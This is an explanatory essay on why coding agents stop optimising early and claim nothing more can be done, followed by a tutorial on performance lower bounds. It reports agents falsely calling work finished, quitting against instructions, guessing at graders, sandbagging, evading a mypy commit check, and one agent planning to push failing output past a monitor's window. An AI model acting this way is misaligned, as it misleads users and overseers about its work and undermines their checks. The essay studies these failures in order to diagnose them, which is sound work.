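According to Alibaba Cloud, the runs that stopped early did so because the model had made no tool calls for five rounds in a row, having "concluded it could no longer make progress". That conclusion is Alibaba's interpretation of the missing tool calls. The model might also have been repeating a summary of its work, waiting for an answer from a user, or trying to call a tool in a form the harness does not recognise. Alibaba Cloud quotes none of the final messages and does not say which of the four models stopped this way or after how long. If a model did choose to end its run at 3.3×, it stopped when the code could still have been made at least three times faster. It is unknown whether the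 model also claimed that no further speedup was possible.

Alibaba was also comparing its new model with rivals on a single task it chose. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's models, although Claude Opus 4.6 slightly outperformed Qwen3.7-Max on another kernel benchmark in the same post, producing faster kernels for 98% of problems compared with 96%. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that no independent benchmark has validated the result.

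### Agents that kept going

Agents do not always stop after the first easy gain. *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?* (September 2026) describes three projects in which Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, worked on scientific software for up to a night without human help. In one, it tried about 60 ideas for speeding up openTSNE, a mature package for drawing maps of large datasets. It kept 34 of them, which made the main calculation 4.4 to 7.7 times faster on 500,000 data points. In another, it wrote a new program for scoring the activity of groups of genes that took 2.2 seconds on a job that took the fastest existing tool five minutes.

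The third project is the most relevant to claims about limits. The agent had to count small patterns of connections in networks, which is usually done with Orca, an algorithm designed by experts. The agent devised a different algorithm that processed a network of human proteins in 13 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for Orca. On random networks, Orca's running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of connections, while the new program's grew with the square. A minimum running time calculated on the assumption that Orca's method was fixed would have been far too high.

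These are three projects that worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed. People chose the problems, defined what counted as correct and supplied a way to verify it, and the software's maintainers reviewed the results.

In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, Bader, Chhabra and colleagues also let Claude Opus 5 work on code that experts had tuned by hand. Their program, VieCut, splits a network in two by cutting links with the smallest possible total weight. The agent ran in a loop with no end point. It proposed a change, measured the program on 53 test networks, and kept the change only if the average running time fell and every answer stayed the same. It ran 44 experiments and kept 23 of the changes, at a cost of about $350.

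The size of the gain depended on what the experts had tuned for. On real-world networks, which had guided the original tuning, the program became 1.28× faster on one processor thread and 1.63× faster on 32. On artificial networks designed to be difficult, it became 6.26× and 127× faster. One of the largest improvements involved a queue whose size depended on the value of the minimum cut. This design was sensible for the original networks, where the value was small, but on one artificial network the queue took up about 200 gigabytes. An agent that had given up at the start would have missed all of these gains. The agent tuned the program on the same 53 networks used to measure them, so the gains on new networks may be smaller.

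Neither project shows that Opus 5 no longer quits too early. For VieCut, the agent did not decide when to stop because it ran in the endless loop.

Outside optimisation, agents often stop too late. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 bug-fixing runs by eight open models. It found that stopping as soon as the agent's own tests passed would have saved from under 1% to 57% of the cost, depending on the model and harness. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to repair tasks that agents could not get past without outside help. Nearly every run that needed help collected enough evidence to recognise this, yet a third of them continued until the budget ran out. So agents do not simply have a general tendency to give up or to declare things impossible.

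### No measured rate of false ceilings

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rate for how often coding agents wrongly claim that code cannot be made faster. People who build optimisation systems do expect it to happen, and their design choices reflect experience with agents that got stuck. *KernelArc* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system, warns that a single agent can "mistake a search-trajectory ceiling for a hardware ceiling", meaning that it runs out of ideas and concludes that the hardware can go no faster. The system in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) does not accept an agent's conclusion that nothing is left to try. It erases part of the record of past attempts and gives the current best kernel to a fresh agent. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people stepped in only when progress levelled off, usually to steer the agents towards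 bolder changes.

Two studies come closer to measuring a rate, though both address other questions. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether they could still succeed, then worked out what would have happened if each run had ended at the first prediction of "impossible". Stopping there would have wrongly ended 2.2% of runs for a Claude Opus model and 6.6% for GPT-5.2. A claim that code cannot be made faster is harder to check than these predictions, which can be compared with how the run turned out, because failing to find a faster version doesn't show that none exists.

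*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) measured how often agents stopped without enough evidence that they had finished. The researchers started the agents partway through artificial tasks, with some of the necessary information still missing. The agents stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs under an existing method for deciding when to stop, and in none under a stricter rule. Every run began from a situation designed to tempt the agent into stopping, so these results are little guide to how often agents stop too early in ordinary work.

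Researchers could get a first estimate from existing benchmarks. Each task in GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite has an expert's solution that is permitted under the task's rules and has a known running time. If an agent claims in its closing message that the code cannot be made faster, but the agent's solution is slower than the expert's, the claim is false. Counting these false claims would give a minimum rate, because the claim could also be false on tasks where the agent matched the expert.

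Any such estimate would need repeating for new models. PerfAgent's results come from GPT-5.1, and Redwood Research's observations come mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The newest model in the optimisation studies is Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and there appear to be no comparable results for models released since August.

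## Why agents stop, and why they say nothing more can be done

An agent may stop early because it has misunderstood the code, because its training rewarded stopping, because it expects the work to pass the next check, because of a product setting, or because it is holding back on purpose. If the agent misunderstood the code, its closing message usually contains the mistake, and correcting it should get the agent to continue. If something else made it stop, the technical reason it gives may be an afterthought, and refuting that reason may only bring another.

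### Mistakes about the machine or the task

An agent that stops through honest error has wrongly concluded that the limit it reports is real. It may have counted work that the task does not require, for example by assuming that Hume's test needs 4,096 loads. Or its profiler may have missed the bottleneck, as in the NumPy text-replacement task. Either way, the agent is likely to name a specific obstacle and to make the same mistake regardless of how much time and money it has left. It is likely to speed up the code further once it has the missing fact.

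Hume's session fits this explanation well, since the agent found the trick after he gave it a hint. By his account, most human applicants also assume that memory is the limit, and a training penalty on long answers can't explain their mistake. PerfAgent's results also support the explanation, because profiles helped agents beyond what extra turns did.

An agent can also be wrong because it did not check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which models had to work out the result of small, misleading programs, such as one with a function that silently caps an input. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the wrong result 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did. A model that guesses what a function does from its name is honestly mistaken about code it could have read. An agent makes a similar mistake when it reports a memory limit without checking whether the program needs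 every load. Honest error explains the false claim in such cases, but not why the agent skipped the check. Anthropic warns that the test is simple and short, while failures like this are most likely in long sessions.

### What training may have rewarded

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that some agents have developed a drive to stop. He has seen it mostly in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. It also occurs when the agent only has to improve a number it can easily measure, especially after a period without progress. An agent is in that position when its last few optimisations have failed. The Redwood Research account of agents claiming that something is impossible concerns the same two models, so the two reports are probably not independent evidence.

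In some runs, Greenblatt gave agents very specific conditions for stopping. The agents checked, correctly found that they had not met the conditions, and stopped anyway, giving a reason that made no sense or plainly broke the instructions. He says that they would have made more progress if he had made them continue. A mistake about the conditions therefore cannot explain why they stopped, but they may have sincerely misjudged whether more work would help. Greenblatt does not say how many runs ended this way.

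Greenblatt proposes several causes, most of which lie in reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Developers may subtract from the score for length, time or cost. This does no harm if the penalty matches what the user would pay for more progress, but the two may differ. Suppose each further hour of work has a 5% chance of earning one more point and lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Continuing then loses 0.05 points an hour on average, so the model learns to stop, even if the user would gladly pay for twenty more hours. Greenblatt expects a mismatch on his own tasks because further progress on long tasks is often hard to measure, whereas the penalty always applies.

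Models may also have learned to stop early because of limits on their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When a long session fills the window, some harnesses replace the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction, and others end the run. A model trained in the second kind of harness would have scored badly whenever it failed to finish before the window filled, and it might carry the habit of stopping early over to harnesses that do summarise. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before its window filled. He has seen little of this in Opus 4.6 with a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but that model often stopped long before it got near the limit. Either it learned the habit with shorter windows, or it stopped for some other reason.

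Developers also train models not to repeat themselves endlessly. Greenblatt suggests that models may have learned from this to avoid anything that resembles being stuck. A series of failed experiments looks much like being stuck, even though it is a normal part of optimising code.

When several agents work on one project, later agents can adopt a conclusion from an earlier session. Greenblatt has seen an agent finish its own part and write in the shared notes that the whole project was complete. Later agents often went along with the note, even when they found contrary evidence. He doesn't know why notes saying that much more work remains don't spread in the same way. Agents could also come to treat a note that a kernel has reached the memory limit as established fact.

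Early stops might also be ordinary errors that happen to have large consequences. A single decision to stop ends the run, while a single decision to do a bit more goes unnoticed. If an agent passes 50 points at which it could stop, and wrongly does so with a probability of only 2% at each, the chance that it stops too early is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Greenblatt doubts that random error explains most of what he has observed, because it should also produce some absurdly thorough agents, and he hasn't seen any. But researchers in the bug-fixing studies did see some agents like this, which kept working long after they had a correct fix. Although those studies used different models and tasks, they make random error harder to dismiss.

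People who replied to Greenblatt suggested other causes. One had heard that training environments often check only part of the task, so a model can get full marks without finishing it. This is hearsay, but anyone with access to the environments could check it. Another suggested narrative completion, in which models learn from human writing that stories and projects end, and write the ending when the time seems right. If so, the tendency should be present before reinforcement learning begins. A third noted that most training documents and tasks probably fit inside the context window, so models get little training on longer work.

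One reply described the opposite tendency in Opus 4.6. When the user told an agent he was busy and said goodbye, the agent took this as permission to start a new set of calculations. Both accounts can be right, because an agent may start work nobody asked for and still fail to finish a long job.

Nobody outside the companies can see what the training rewarded, so all of these explanations are guesses from behaviour. If a drive to stop were the main reason agents fall short, pushing them to continue should help a lot. Anthropic reports one such comparison, on a benchmark in which models write attacks against 41 known security holes in V8, a JavaScript engine. One version of the harness sends messages encouraging the model to use its whole budget when it tries to stop too early, and telling it to finish near the end. With these messages, Opus 4.8 rose from 5.02 to 5.45 out of 16 points and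 Opus 4.7 from 3.46 to 3.66, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 3.37 to 3.17. These are small differences over three trials each. Either the models rarely stopped early on these tasks, or the extra turns didn't help them much.

### Guessing what will be checked

Agents may also stop once they have done enough to pass the check they expect. Fu describes this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, drawing on experience of training and evaluating large models. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a few easy tests of its own, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. Monitoring for cheating would not catch this, because the agent did not alter any tests or exploit a loophole. Fu gives a minimal example from work at Google DeepMind, in which an agent writes a correct test that an empty list should give an empty list,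 then writes a program that always returns an empty list.

An agent optimising code that expects a grader to look for passing tests and some speedup would stop after the first clear gain. Its stopping points should cluster just above the target it knows or imagines, and raising the target should raise them. Hume's agent stopped after it had passed the hiring threshold, which fits this explanation if the agent knew the threshold, but honest error would explain it just as well.

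Fu gives no rate and says the underlying cause is still unclear. Some of the supporting evidence applies poorly to optimisation. In one OpenAI training run that Fu cites, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Speeding up code is much closer to a test of ability. Fu also cites a coding case, in which an agent failed to reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent inferred that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

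Anthropic found similar reasoning while training Opus 4.8. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task, such as choosing what to submit based on what a hidden test would catch. The clearest examples came early in training, and researchers did not see similar ones in the final model. A preliminary analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering a grader, without being prompted to or saying so, in about 5% of sampled episodes. The analysis classified 0.5% of all sampled episodes as attempts to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not yet trust this method to give precise rates.

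In one incident during Anthropic's internal use, the harness had a second model that read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and sent the agent, Opus 4.8, back to work if tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the second model was wrong, because some failing tests revealed little about the quality of its solution. It planned to stop writing "failed" and to produce enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. The agent may have sincerely believed that its work was good enough, but it put its effort into getting past the check rather than passing the tests.

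### More errors, less effort

A small experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, varied how much work appeared to remain. The model had to add an automatic check to a Python package. The check blocks any change while mypy, a tool that finds mismatched data types, reports errors. The model's instructions were to fix any errors and then commit its work (save it to the project's history). The experimenters planted 10, 51 or 258 errors and ran the model 100 times at each level.

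| Errors planted | Runs that quit without committing | Quitting runs that edited nothing | Median steps before quitting | Commits that evaded the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 25 of 40 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 33 of 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 22 of 22 |

When there were more errors, the model mostly gave up before repairing any. Runs that evaded the check, for example by switching it off, did not become detectably more common, though 100 runs per level were only enough to detect a change of about 19 percentage points or more. In one run with 258 errors, the model's closing message described the blocked commit as a success, on the grounds that it proved the new check worked. In another run, the model wrote that the existing errors were not part of the requirements, although its instructions were to fix them.

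Mypy had listed every error, so ignorance of the remaining work can't explain why the runs quit early. The model reacted to the length of the list without working out how long the repairs would take. With 258 errors, a complete repair would not have fit within the 100-step limit, so giving up on one was realistic. But the runs that quit used only a small part of those steps.

The experimenters then added a sentence about grading to the version with 258 errors. Without that sentence, 2 runs in 100 began a repair that mypy confirmed. With credit offered only for a clean commit, 1 in 100 did, and with credit offered for each error fixed, 41 did. The experimenters think 41 understates the effect, because 18 runs reached the step limit in the middle of repairs. It could also be too high, because mypy usually stops checking when it finds a syntax error. One published run ended with a single syntax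 error and a score of 0.996, but many of the other errors may still have been there.

The large effect of one sentence fits the idea that agents respond to the reward they expect. It does not show that the same sentence would work in optimisation, where the task has no list of errors and each speedup already counts as progress. Qwen3-Coder-30B also does not write out any reasoning before it acts, unlike most of the models in the optimisation studies.

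### Settings in the product

A change to the harness or its default settings can make agents stop earlier even if the model stays the same. The early stopping should then begin on a particular date and affect only people who use that product. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* describes a possible example from Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director who audited Claude Code sessions. Her team used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. It caught no violations before early March 2026 and about ten a day afterwards, including giving up early, dodging responsibility and asking for unnecessary permission. The absence of earlier violations may partly reflect when the team began using the hook, a date that TechRadar does not give.

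Laurenzo linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic replied that the change affected only the display, and pointed to other changes in how long the model reasons. Later in April the company published a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to reduce long waits. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
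- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. The agent carried on with less and less memory of why it had made its choices.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction limited messages between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

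The date of the first change fits the rise in Laurenzo's count. A model that reasons less before each step may consider fewer alternatives before it gives up, and Hume saw a longer thinking budget turn a failure into a success on the same problem. The bug could have made agents forget ideas they had not yet tried. The word limit probably came too late to affect the audit, because TechRadar describes medium effort as still the default. Anthropic does not list early stopping among the symptoms. If the settings were responsible, the count should have fallen again after the fixes, but nobody has published counts from the hook for those weeks.

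These changes cannot explain early stopping in general. They affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own products, but not when developers used the models through its API. Greenblatt saw the same behaviour in Opus 4.5, and PerfAgent's comparison used a model from OpenAI.

### Holding back on purpose

An agent that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could hide this by falsely claiming that the code cannot be made faster. Such an agent would be able to write a faster program but choose not to, and its results should get worse when it has something to gain from a poor result. There is little sign of this in optimisation. Xinya Du has run a preliminary sandbagging experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels. The sessions grew longer, so even if the result holds up, it is not evidence of early stopping.

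Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 780 transcripts of Opus 4.8 on tests of dangerous abilities, 240 of them on AI research and development. Another model scored each transcript, and a researcher read the five that looked suspicious. None showed clear signs of sandbagging. This was a light check, and it would miss a model that held back without writing anything revealing.

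Results with older models depend on how artificial the situation is. *When does Claude sabotage code* reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, often sabotaged code in a scenario that set its goals against its instructions. In more realistic settings with subtle hints about the client, the quality of its code did not depend on its preference for or against the company.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

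Greenblatt does not think the agents he watched were consciously misbehaving, although they often recognised the problem when he asked. Their admissions are weak evidence of what caused it, because the model is rereading a record of the session and the question itself suggests that something went wrong. He would accept an agent stopping to avoid compaction if it said so, but he objects when it stops for that reason and reports that the work is complete.

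The Opus 4.8 system card includes five failures that people had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen, and none involves a performance limit. The closest concerns a label in the Claude app that shows which language the user is dictating in. The agent left the label out of the Claude Code screens and said that these had no language picker. When the user asked why it had skipped them, it replied that it had partly assumed the change should stay small. It then read the code and found that dictation on those screens did use a language. Its first reason was false and easy to check, but nobody can tell whether the second was true. An agent could similarly say "the kernel is memory-bound" when it has really just decided how much work to do.

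In another of the five, the agent gave no excuse for stopping. During a three-day session, the user asked it to run a scan and check that the resulting billing figures were right. After a long struggle to get the scan running, the agent reported that it had completed and asked if the user needed anything else. It had not looked at the billing figures. It seems to have honestly mistaken finishing the scan for finishing the task, and this kind of mistake becomes more likely as sessions get longer.

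The card also contains a hint that Opus 4.8 sometimes recognised its own shortcuts. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. According to its review, those discussions prominently featured Opus 4.8 stopping early and "framing this as a principled limitation". The review added that there was interpretability evidence (from the model's internal activity) "suggesting awareness of the shortcut". It recommended connecting this more clearly to trial users' complaints about early stopping, needless questions and advice to go to bed.

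Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but neither example in the card's section on internal activity involves early stopping. In one, the model described an image that nobody had attached, while a component of its internal activity associated with missing attachments was active. In the other, it gave up a correct claim when a user objected, while a component associated with something "not legitimate" was active. These examples show what evidence of a knowingly false excuse could look like. The only public evidence of such excuses for early stopping is one sentence by a model summarising other people's discussions.

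*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* goes further and concludes from that sentence that the model knows its reason is only an excuse. This does not follow, because an agent can know that it is taking a shortcut and still believe that the limit it cites is real, as a tired engineer might.

Reading the agent's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring this text misses any reasoning that never appears in it. The Qwen experiment somewhat supports that concern. The promise of partial credit greatly changed the model's behaviour, yet the model mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 runs that included this promise. It mentioned grading in 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, where it did far less work.

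### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by holding the code fixed and changing one thing around it. They would take an optimisation task with a known faster solution and, partway through a run, save the current program, its measured times and the list of failed attempts. Then they would start many copies of the agent from that point and count how often each version stops soon afterwards and how often it claims nothing more is possible. Kirk, Souly and colleagues use a related method in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, placing models partway through a run to see whether the models continue sabotage.

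| What changes while the code stays the same | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent sees a profile that reveals the bottleneck | False limits become rarer, which points to honest error |
| More of the context window is already full | Stops become more common, which points to learned avoidance of running out |
| The instructions state a much larger budget | Stops become rarer, which points to a concern with cost |
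| The notes from an earlier session call the work unfinished instead of finished | Stops become rarer, which points to inherited conclusions |
| The instructions reward every further speedup instead of a fixed target | Stops move well past the target, which points to guessing at the grader |
| The same model runs at a higher effort setting | Stops become rarer, which points to product settings |
| A fast result would have consequences the model disfavours | Results get worse, which points to deliberate underperformance |

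An agent that ignores the larger budget might be following a habit from training, which could persist whatever budget the instructions mention, or it might sincerely believe the code can't be made faster. Adding the profile would help to tell these apart, because an agent that is sincerely mistaken should change its conclusion once it has the missing fact. Filling the context window also gives the agent more text to read, which can confuse it. To separate that effect from the lack of room, researchers would need a comparison run with the same added text and a larger window.

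The number of runs matters too, because agents vary so much from one attempt to the next. An experiment needs about 80 runs in each condition to reliably distinguish an agent that stops in 20% of runs from one that stops in 40%.

The closing messages would be as informative as the stops. Suppose an agent describes a program as limited by memory when the agent's context window is nearly full, but lists three promising ideas for speeding up the same program when the window is nearly empty. The memory limit cannot have made it stop, because the program and the machine are the same in both cases.

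## Calculating the least time a task could take

Calculating a lower bound takes little more than counting and division, but deciding which work every permitted program has to do is hard. The shop's agent got this wrong when it counted the ten billion comparisons in its own loop as required work.

Overstating the machine's speed or leaving out necessary work gives a lower bound that is below the true minimum time. The bound is still valid, and at worst it suggests room for improvement that doesn't exist. Understating the speed or counting work that a cleverer program could skip can put the bound above the true minimum, making achievable speedups look impossible. So when a figure is uncertain, it is safer to use the faster rate and the smaller amount of work.

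### Work, data and waiting

The calculation has three parts:

1. Count the operations that every permitted program must perform, and divide by the machine's peak rate.
2. Count the bytes that must travel between memory and the processor, and divide by the memory bandwidth.
3. Find the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, and add up the time those steps take.

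No program can finish sooner than the largest of the three times:

T ≥ max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes ÷ bandwidth, length of the dependent chain)

The formula uses the largest time, not the sum, because a machine can calculate, move data and wait for a result at the same time. A program that does these one after another takes the sum, which can be up to three times as long.

For the second part, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) assumes the best case. It counts each distinct input and each output once, and leaves out intermediate results that a program could keep on the chip. Some machines need more than three terms. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for an AI accelerator made by Huawei, calculates a separate time for each of six hardware units and takes the largest. In 63% of its 1,060 test cases,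 the largest time was for a unit that moves data.

The third part matters when each fetch depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose ten million records of 64 bytes each are scattered through memory, and each record holds the address of the next. If every fetch takes 100 nanoseconds, following the whole chain takes at least a second. The records total 640 megabytes, which memory with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second could deliver in 6.4 milliseconds. Someone who calculated only the time to move the data would think a program that takes one second could run more than 150 times faster, but no program can achieve that while the records are linked this way.

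Many chains come from the program's design rather than the task. If the program can store the same records in order in one block of memory, it can calculate every address in advance, and the one-second bound disappears. A loop that adds up a billion numbers one after another is a chain of almost a billion additions, but a program can instead add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 30 rounds. With floating-point numbers, which computers store to a limited number of digits, the new order changes the rounding slightly, so whether the program can use the shorter chain depends on how exact the answer has to be.

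### The roofline model

The first two terms are the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, introduced for processors with several cores. They write it as a limit on speed:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, bandwidth × operational intensity)

Operational intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit on a program's speed rises in a slanted line and then runs flat, like a roof. Memory bandwidth limits programs under the slanted part, and arithmetic speed limits those under the flat part. The two parts meet at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program could reach the machine's peak rate.

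The ridge point depends on the machine. One AMD processor in the paper had a ridge point of about 1 operation per byte. Its successor had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate but the same memory bandwidth, which raised the ridge point to 4.4. A program with an intensity of 2 would be limited by arithmetic on the older chip and by memory on the newer one, so the limit found on one machine can't be assumed to hold on another.

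A program's intensity can change too. In a simulation of magnetic fluids, the processors' caches (small, fast memories close to the cores) were loading data from main memory that the program was about to overwrite. Using an instruction that skips this load raised the intensity from 0.70 to 1.07 operations per byte, which raised the speed limit set by memory by about half. Calculating the least time for a task therefore requires the smallest memory traffic that any permitted program could have, which may be less than an agent measures in its own program.

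Williams and colleagues also draw lower lines, called ceilings, under the roof. Each one limits programs that lack a particular optimisation. The older AMD processor can perform at most 17.6 billion operations per second. A program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications can't exceed 8.8 billion, and one that also fails to keep several calculations going at once can't exceed 2.2 billion. A program running at 2.2 billion has reached a limit for code of its kind, but that limit is only an eighth of the roof.

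Peak rates can come from a data sheet or from a measurement, but a measured rate may be too low. On an Intel server in the same paper, a standard test of memory bandwidth reached 5.9 gigabytes per second, while the theoretical peak for reads was 21.3. A program that multiplied sparse matrices moved data at 11.1 gigabytes per second on the same server, because its data was small enough for a hardware filter to remove needless traffic between the processors. A least time calculated from the measured 5.9 would have been almost twice as long as the program actually took to move its data.

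Critics objected that the model ignores memory latency, the delay before requested data arrives. Williams and colleagues replied that a program which fails to request data early enough appears under one of the lower memory ceilings. This covers delays that a program can hide by requesting data in advance, but not the linked records, where it can't request a record until the previous one arrives. The dependent chain therefore needs a separate term. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline on Manycore* lists depth, which corresponds to the length of that chain, separately from operations and data movement.

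### Two examples on an H100

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 accelerator lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the SXM version. It also lists a starred peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. According to a footnote in one edition (NVIDIA, 2024), the star means that the figure assumes sparsity, where the hardware skips zeros, and the rate is half as high without it. The peak for ordinary data is therefore about 989 trillion operations per second.

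Suppose that the task is to multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The standard method takes one multiplication and one addition for each combination of row, column and position along them:

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations
137 billion ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 ms

The program has to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number:

3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 101 megabytes
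101 megabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 0.03 ms

The bound is the larger time, 0.14 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. The intensity confirms this, because the program performs about 1,365 operations per byte, which is above the H100's ridge point of about 295.

This bound depends heavily on the number format, because the chip has separate circuits with very different speeds. The table shows the arithmetic time for the same product, using the data sheet's rates without sparsity.

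| Format | Trillion operations per second | Least time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 2.05 ms |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 495 | 0.28 ms |
| 16-bit | 989 | 0.14 ms |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.07 ms |

An agent can correctly report that its 32-bit program, which runs in 2.1 milliseconds, is within 3% of the peak for 32-bit arithmetic. The program could still become many times faster if the task tolerates 16-bit arithmetic.

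The second task is to add two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers. The program reads 2 gigabytes for each list and writes 2 gigabytes of results:

6 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 1.8 ms

The fastest circuits work only on matrix products, so the rate of 989 trillion operations per second doesn't apply here. Even at the 32-bit rate of 67 trillion, a billion additions take a few hundredths of a millisecond. Memory speed is the limit, so faster arithmetic would not shorten the task.

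### When each kernel is at its limit but the program is not

In neural networks, a common step after an addition is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. As a separate kernel, ReLU reads the billion sums back from memory and writes a billion results. That is another 4 gigabytes and takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, so the two kernels together need

10 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 3.0 ms.

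Suppose an agent gets both kernels down to these times. A profiler would show the memory running at full speed in each, and the agent could truthfully say that neither kernel can be made faster. The program can still be made faster by combining the two kernels into one, which is called fusion. The fused kernel adds two numbers, replaces a negative sum with zero while the sum is still on the chip, and writes only the final result. It moves 6 gigabytes and needs 1.8 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.67×.

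The limit on the ReLU kernel was correct for a kernel that has to read its input from main memory, but the sums were only there because the first kernel had written them there. The 1.8-millisecond figure likewise applies only if the results have to be written to memory. If the program only needs their total, a fused kernel can add them up as it computes them, so it reads 4 gigabytes, writes almost nothing and needs 1.2 milliseconds.

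*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from NVIDIA that calculates lower bounds from a program's source code under different assumptions about fusion. On KernelBench tasks that combine several operations, programs written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, took on average 5.1 times the bound for separate kernels and 21.6 times the bound for fused ones. An agent that stopped at the bound for separate kernels could have missed a further speedup of about fourfold.

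Some of that fourfold gain may be out of reach, because the fused bound assumes that all the data worth keeping fits in on-chip memory. When Huang and colleagues accounted for the real size of that memory, the programs took 10.5 times the recalculated bound. The same programs therefore appeared to have room for a 5×, 10× or 22× speedup, depending on the assumptions used.

The order of operations can matter as much as the data. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and then multiplying the result by a list of 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. Multiplying the second matrix by the list, and then the first matrix by that result, gives the same answer in about 67 million. Huang and colleagues found a realistic case in DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which multiplies four arrays. The worst of the five possible orders needed 22 times as many operations as the best, and the best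 needed about half as many as working from left to right.

### Limits on sorting

Some lower bounds come from a proof about a whole class of algorithms, and they are false ceilings for any program outside that class. The standard textbook example is sorting. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. A sorting program that learns about the order only by comparing two items at a time gets one yes-or-no answer from each comparison. After k comparisons, it can tell apart at most 2ᵏ cases. To sort every possible list correctly, it needs

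2ᵏ ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).

Any comparison sort needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million items in the worst case.

Radix sort makes no comparisons. To sort a million 32-bit numbers, it can put each number into one of 256 bins according to its last eight bits, collect the bins in order, and repeat for the next eight bits. After four passes the list is sorted. The program has then placed a number in a bin four million times and done some counting to find the size of each bin. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only programs that compare items. Radix sort isn't always faster, because it needs keys that it can split into digits, and longer keys take more passes.

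An agent could truthfully report that its merge sort makes nearly the minimum number of comparisons but still might miss a speedup if the keys are short whole numbers, which can be sorted without comparing them to each other. The agent also needs to explain why the program has to sort by comparing, for example because the caller provides only a function that compares two items.

### Limits on moving data

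The count of 101 megabytes for the matrix product assumed that each number moves only once, which is possible only if the fast memory is large enough. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved how much data has to move when it isn't. They treated the steps of a calculation as a game, and *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) summarises the rules. An unlimited supply of blue pebbles represents slow memory, a fixed number of red ones represents fast memory, and each swap between the colours counts as moving a number. For ordinary multiplication of n-by-n matrices with room for S numbers in fast memory, the amount of data moved has to grow at least as fast as n³/√S.

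Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, worked out the constant. With room for M numbers, the traffic is at least 2n³/√M, minus a small correction. Their argument is short:

1. Each step of the calculation multiplies a number from the first matrix by one from the second and adds the product to a number in the result. With a, b and c numbers available from the three matrices, a geometric inequality limits the program to √(abc) different steps.
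2. Divide the run into stretches in which the program reads 2M numbers. During one stretch it has at most those 2M, plus the M already in fast memory.
3. The best use of these 3M numbers is M from each matrix, which allows M√M steps.
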